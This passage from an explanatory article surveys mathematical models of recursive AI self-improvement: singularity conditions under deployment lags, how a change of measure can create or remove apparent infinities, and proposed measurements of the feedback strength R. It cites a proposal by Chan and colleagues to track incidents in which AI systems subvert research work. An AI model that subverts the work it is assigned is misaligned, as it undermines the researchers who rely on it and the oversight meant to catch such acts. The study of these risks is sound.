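Li and colleagues also prove that a fixed deployment lag rules out a singularity for any r when help from AI is delayed and hardening is immediate, as in Burtsev's model. But if r is above 1, the logarithm of capability eventually grows by a factor of r with each lag. With a three-month lag and r at 1.39, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a thousandfold gain would become a millionfold gain in about six months and a trillionfold gain about six months after that.

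Li and colleagues note that their proof applies only if all feedback passes through the lag, so it doesn't cover systems that also have an immediate feedback channel. Measuring today's lag would help to predict the next few years, but it wouldn't show whether the lag can shrink to zero, which is necessary for a singularity under Ord's theorem.

The growth law also depends on developers' future decisions, which cannot be predicted from measurements of present technology. Li and colleagues calculate what would happen if developers gradually moved AI researchers from capabilities to other work, such as safety. At the same value of r and with no lag, moving 47 per cent of them by the time capability had risen tenfold, and 85 per cent by the time it had risen a thousandfold, would produce exponential growth instead of a singularity. Moving a constant share would only postpone the singularity.

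### Some infinities belong to the measure

Taking logarithms can turn super-exponential growth into exponential or linear growth. If capability A follows A' = A × log(A), then log(A) grows exponentially and log(log(A)) grows linearly. But taking logarithms can't remove a singularity, because log(A) becomes infinite at the same time as A.

Other changes of measure can remove a singularity. Suppose that a system gets 1 per cent of its tasks wrong, and that steady engineering work reduces this error rate linearly to zero over ten months. The mean number of tasks between failures is the reciprocal of the error rate, so it rises from 100 to 200 after five months and 1,000 after nine, and becomes infinite after ten. This growth is hyperbolic, and someone who fitted a hyperbola to the early data would correctly forecast the date of the singularity, but on that date the system's reliability only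 rises to 100 per cent.

Ord compares this to the history of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations had a singularity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. A second singularity, at the centre, remained when they changed coordinates.

He applies the same caution to METR's time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress. It is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would take. Suppose an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each hour of work. If that chance is 1 per cent, its time horizon is about 69 hours. At 0.1 per cent it is about 690 hours, and at zero it would be infinite.

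A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer work in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, however long the task. It might still be unable to keep learning on the job or to learn from few examples, and another system might do the same work with far less computing power. METR couldn't detect an infinite horizon with its current tasks, because the longest take 16 hours.

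A measure of efficiency may also go to infinity while other abilities do not improve. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems. Even with unlimited computing power, models trained with current methods might not master work whose quality can't be checked this way.

The opposite mistake is to infer a ceiling on capability from a benchmark that levels off. If a test score is A/(1 + A), where A is capability, the score stays below 100 per cent however large A becomes. It rises from 50 to 99 per cent as A goes from 1 to 99, then by less than one percentage point as A grows another millionfold.

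### Fast progress without amplification, and the reverse

Burtsev warns that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of amplification. Two hypothetical laboratories both have frontier hardening σ of 0.6 and no feedback delay. The first is rich and increases its research effort by 50 per cent every year. Its recursive gain g is 0.3, so R is only 0.5, but its capability settles into almost quadrupling every year. The second is small and keeps its effort constant. Its g is 0.66, so R is 1.1, but if its capability grows by 22 per cent a year at first, it is still growing by only 24 per cent a year five years later.

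Small gains amplify only in the small laboratory, and its equation, if extended indefinitely, leads to a singularity after 83 years. But an observer comparing the two laboratories' progress would almost certainly pick the rich one as the place where gains amplify, and would have trouble seeing any acceleration in the small one. A feedback delay would slow that acceleration further.

Burtsev suggests asking whether successive gains in AI's research ability are becoming more effective at producing further gains. He thinks such a change might be detectable before the most visible phase of acceleration.

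### What would be worth measuring

Burtsev lists the quantities that matter, and other authors propose ways to obtain some of them.

| Quantity | A possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Effect of better AI on research output | A randomised trial in which similar teams work with older or newer models |
| Share of gains that reach the next system (closure) | Records that follow each AI-generated improvement through testing, training and use |
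| Feedback delay | The dates on which developers find an improvement, adopt it and release the system that contains it |
| Frontier hardening | The cost of each further one per cent gain while researchers keep using the same AI model |

Cunningham and colleagues want a trial of the first kind because existing studies of AI's effect on productivity don't relate it to a measured gain in capability. Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that the logarithm of research output varies between similar teams with a standard deviation of 0.5. To distinguish a 15 per cent gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, from their rough estimate of 9 per cent, a trial of two models one point apart would need about 1,400 teams in each group. With models five points apart, about 55 would be enough, but the result would be an average that could hide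 a recent change. (Both figures assume the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power.)

How easily AI labour can replace chips affects how long the feedback lasts as automation spreads, and evidence on this is simpler to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people who make choices between researchers and computing power.

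They also ask laboratories to publish the training compute of models released since 2024 and their research spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would improve estimates of the return to research. By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, though, the usual ratio of growth rates gives too low a value when progress is speeding up, because efficiency has not yet caught up with the extra effort. For example, if the true return is 1, the direct effect d is 0.2, research effort triples every year and the growth rate of efficiency rises by 20 per cent a year, the calculation gives 0.77 instead of 1. The standard method therefore tends to underestimate feedback just when acceleration begins. Cunningham and colleagues list a method for unsteady growth among their future work.

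Ord proposes that leading laboratories report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on checkable tasks. Repeated reports would show whether generation times are falling and whether the reductions are getting smaller.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a broader set of measures because capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI does. These measures include the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers spend their time, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work. A rising capital share would suggest that computing is replacing staff, but it wouldn't show whether the chips were running experiments or AI researchers. Records of researchers' time could reveal a bottleneck, such as people spending more and more of the week checking AI-written code. Chan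 and colleagues recommend that companies and independent organisations start collecting these data, with government support.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that several of these measures, including research benchmarks, efficiency gains and staff opinions, lag behind the automation they are meant to track. It also raises the question of what value of such a measure would indicate too much risk. Amplification has a natural threshold, R = 1, but these measures don't combine into an estimate of R.

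According to Cunningham and colleagues, arguably the most important empirical task is to estimate the strength of the feedback, R, track it, and extrapolate when it might cross the threshold of 1. The extrapolation again depends on an assumed form. Suppose that three measurements of R, taken half a year apart, give 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A straight line through these points reaches 1 two and a half years after the third measurement. An S-shaped curve that levels off at 0.8 fits the same points and never reaches 1. Half a year after the third measurement, the line is at 0.60 and the curve at 0.59.

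Measuring the parts of R separately could distinguish these cases much sooner. If R had risen only because closure rose from 0.375 to 0.625, with the potential gain from AI fixed at 0.8 times the hardening, R could not exceed 0.8, because closure can't exceed 1. If the potential gain itself were rising, there would be no such limit.
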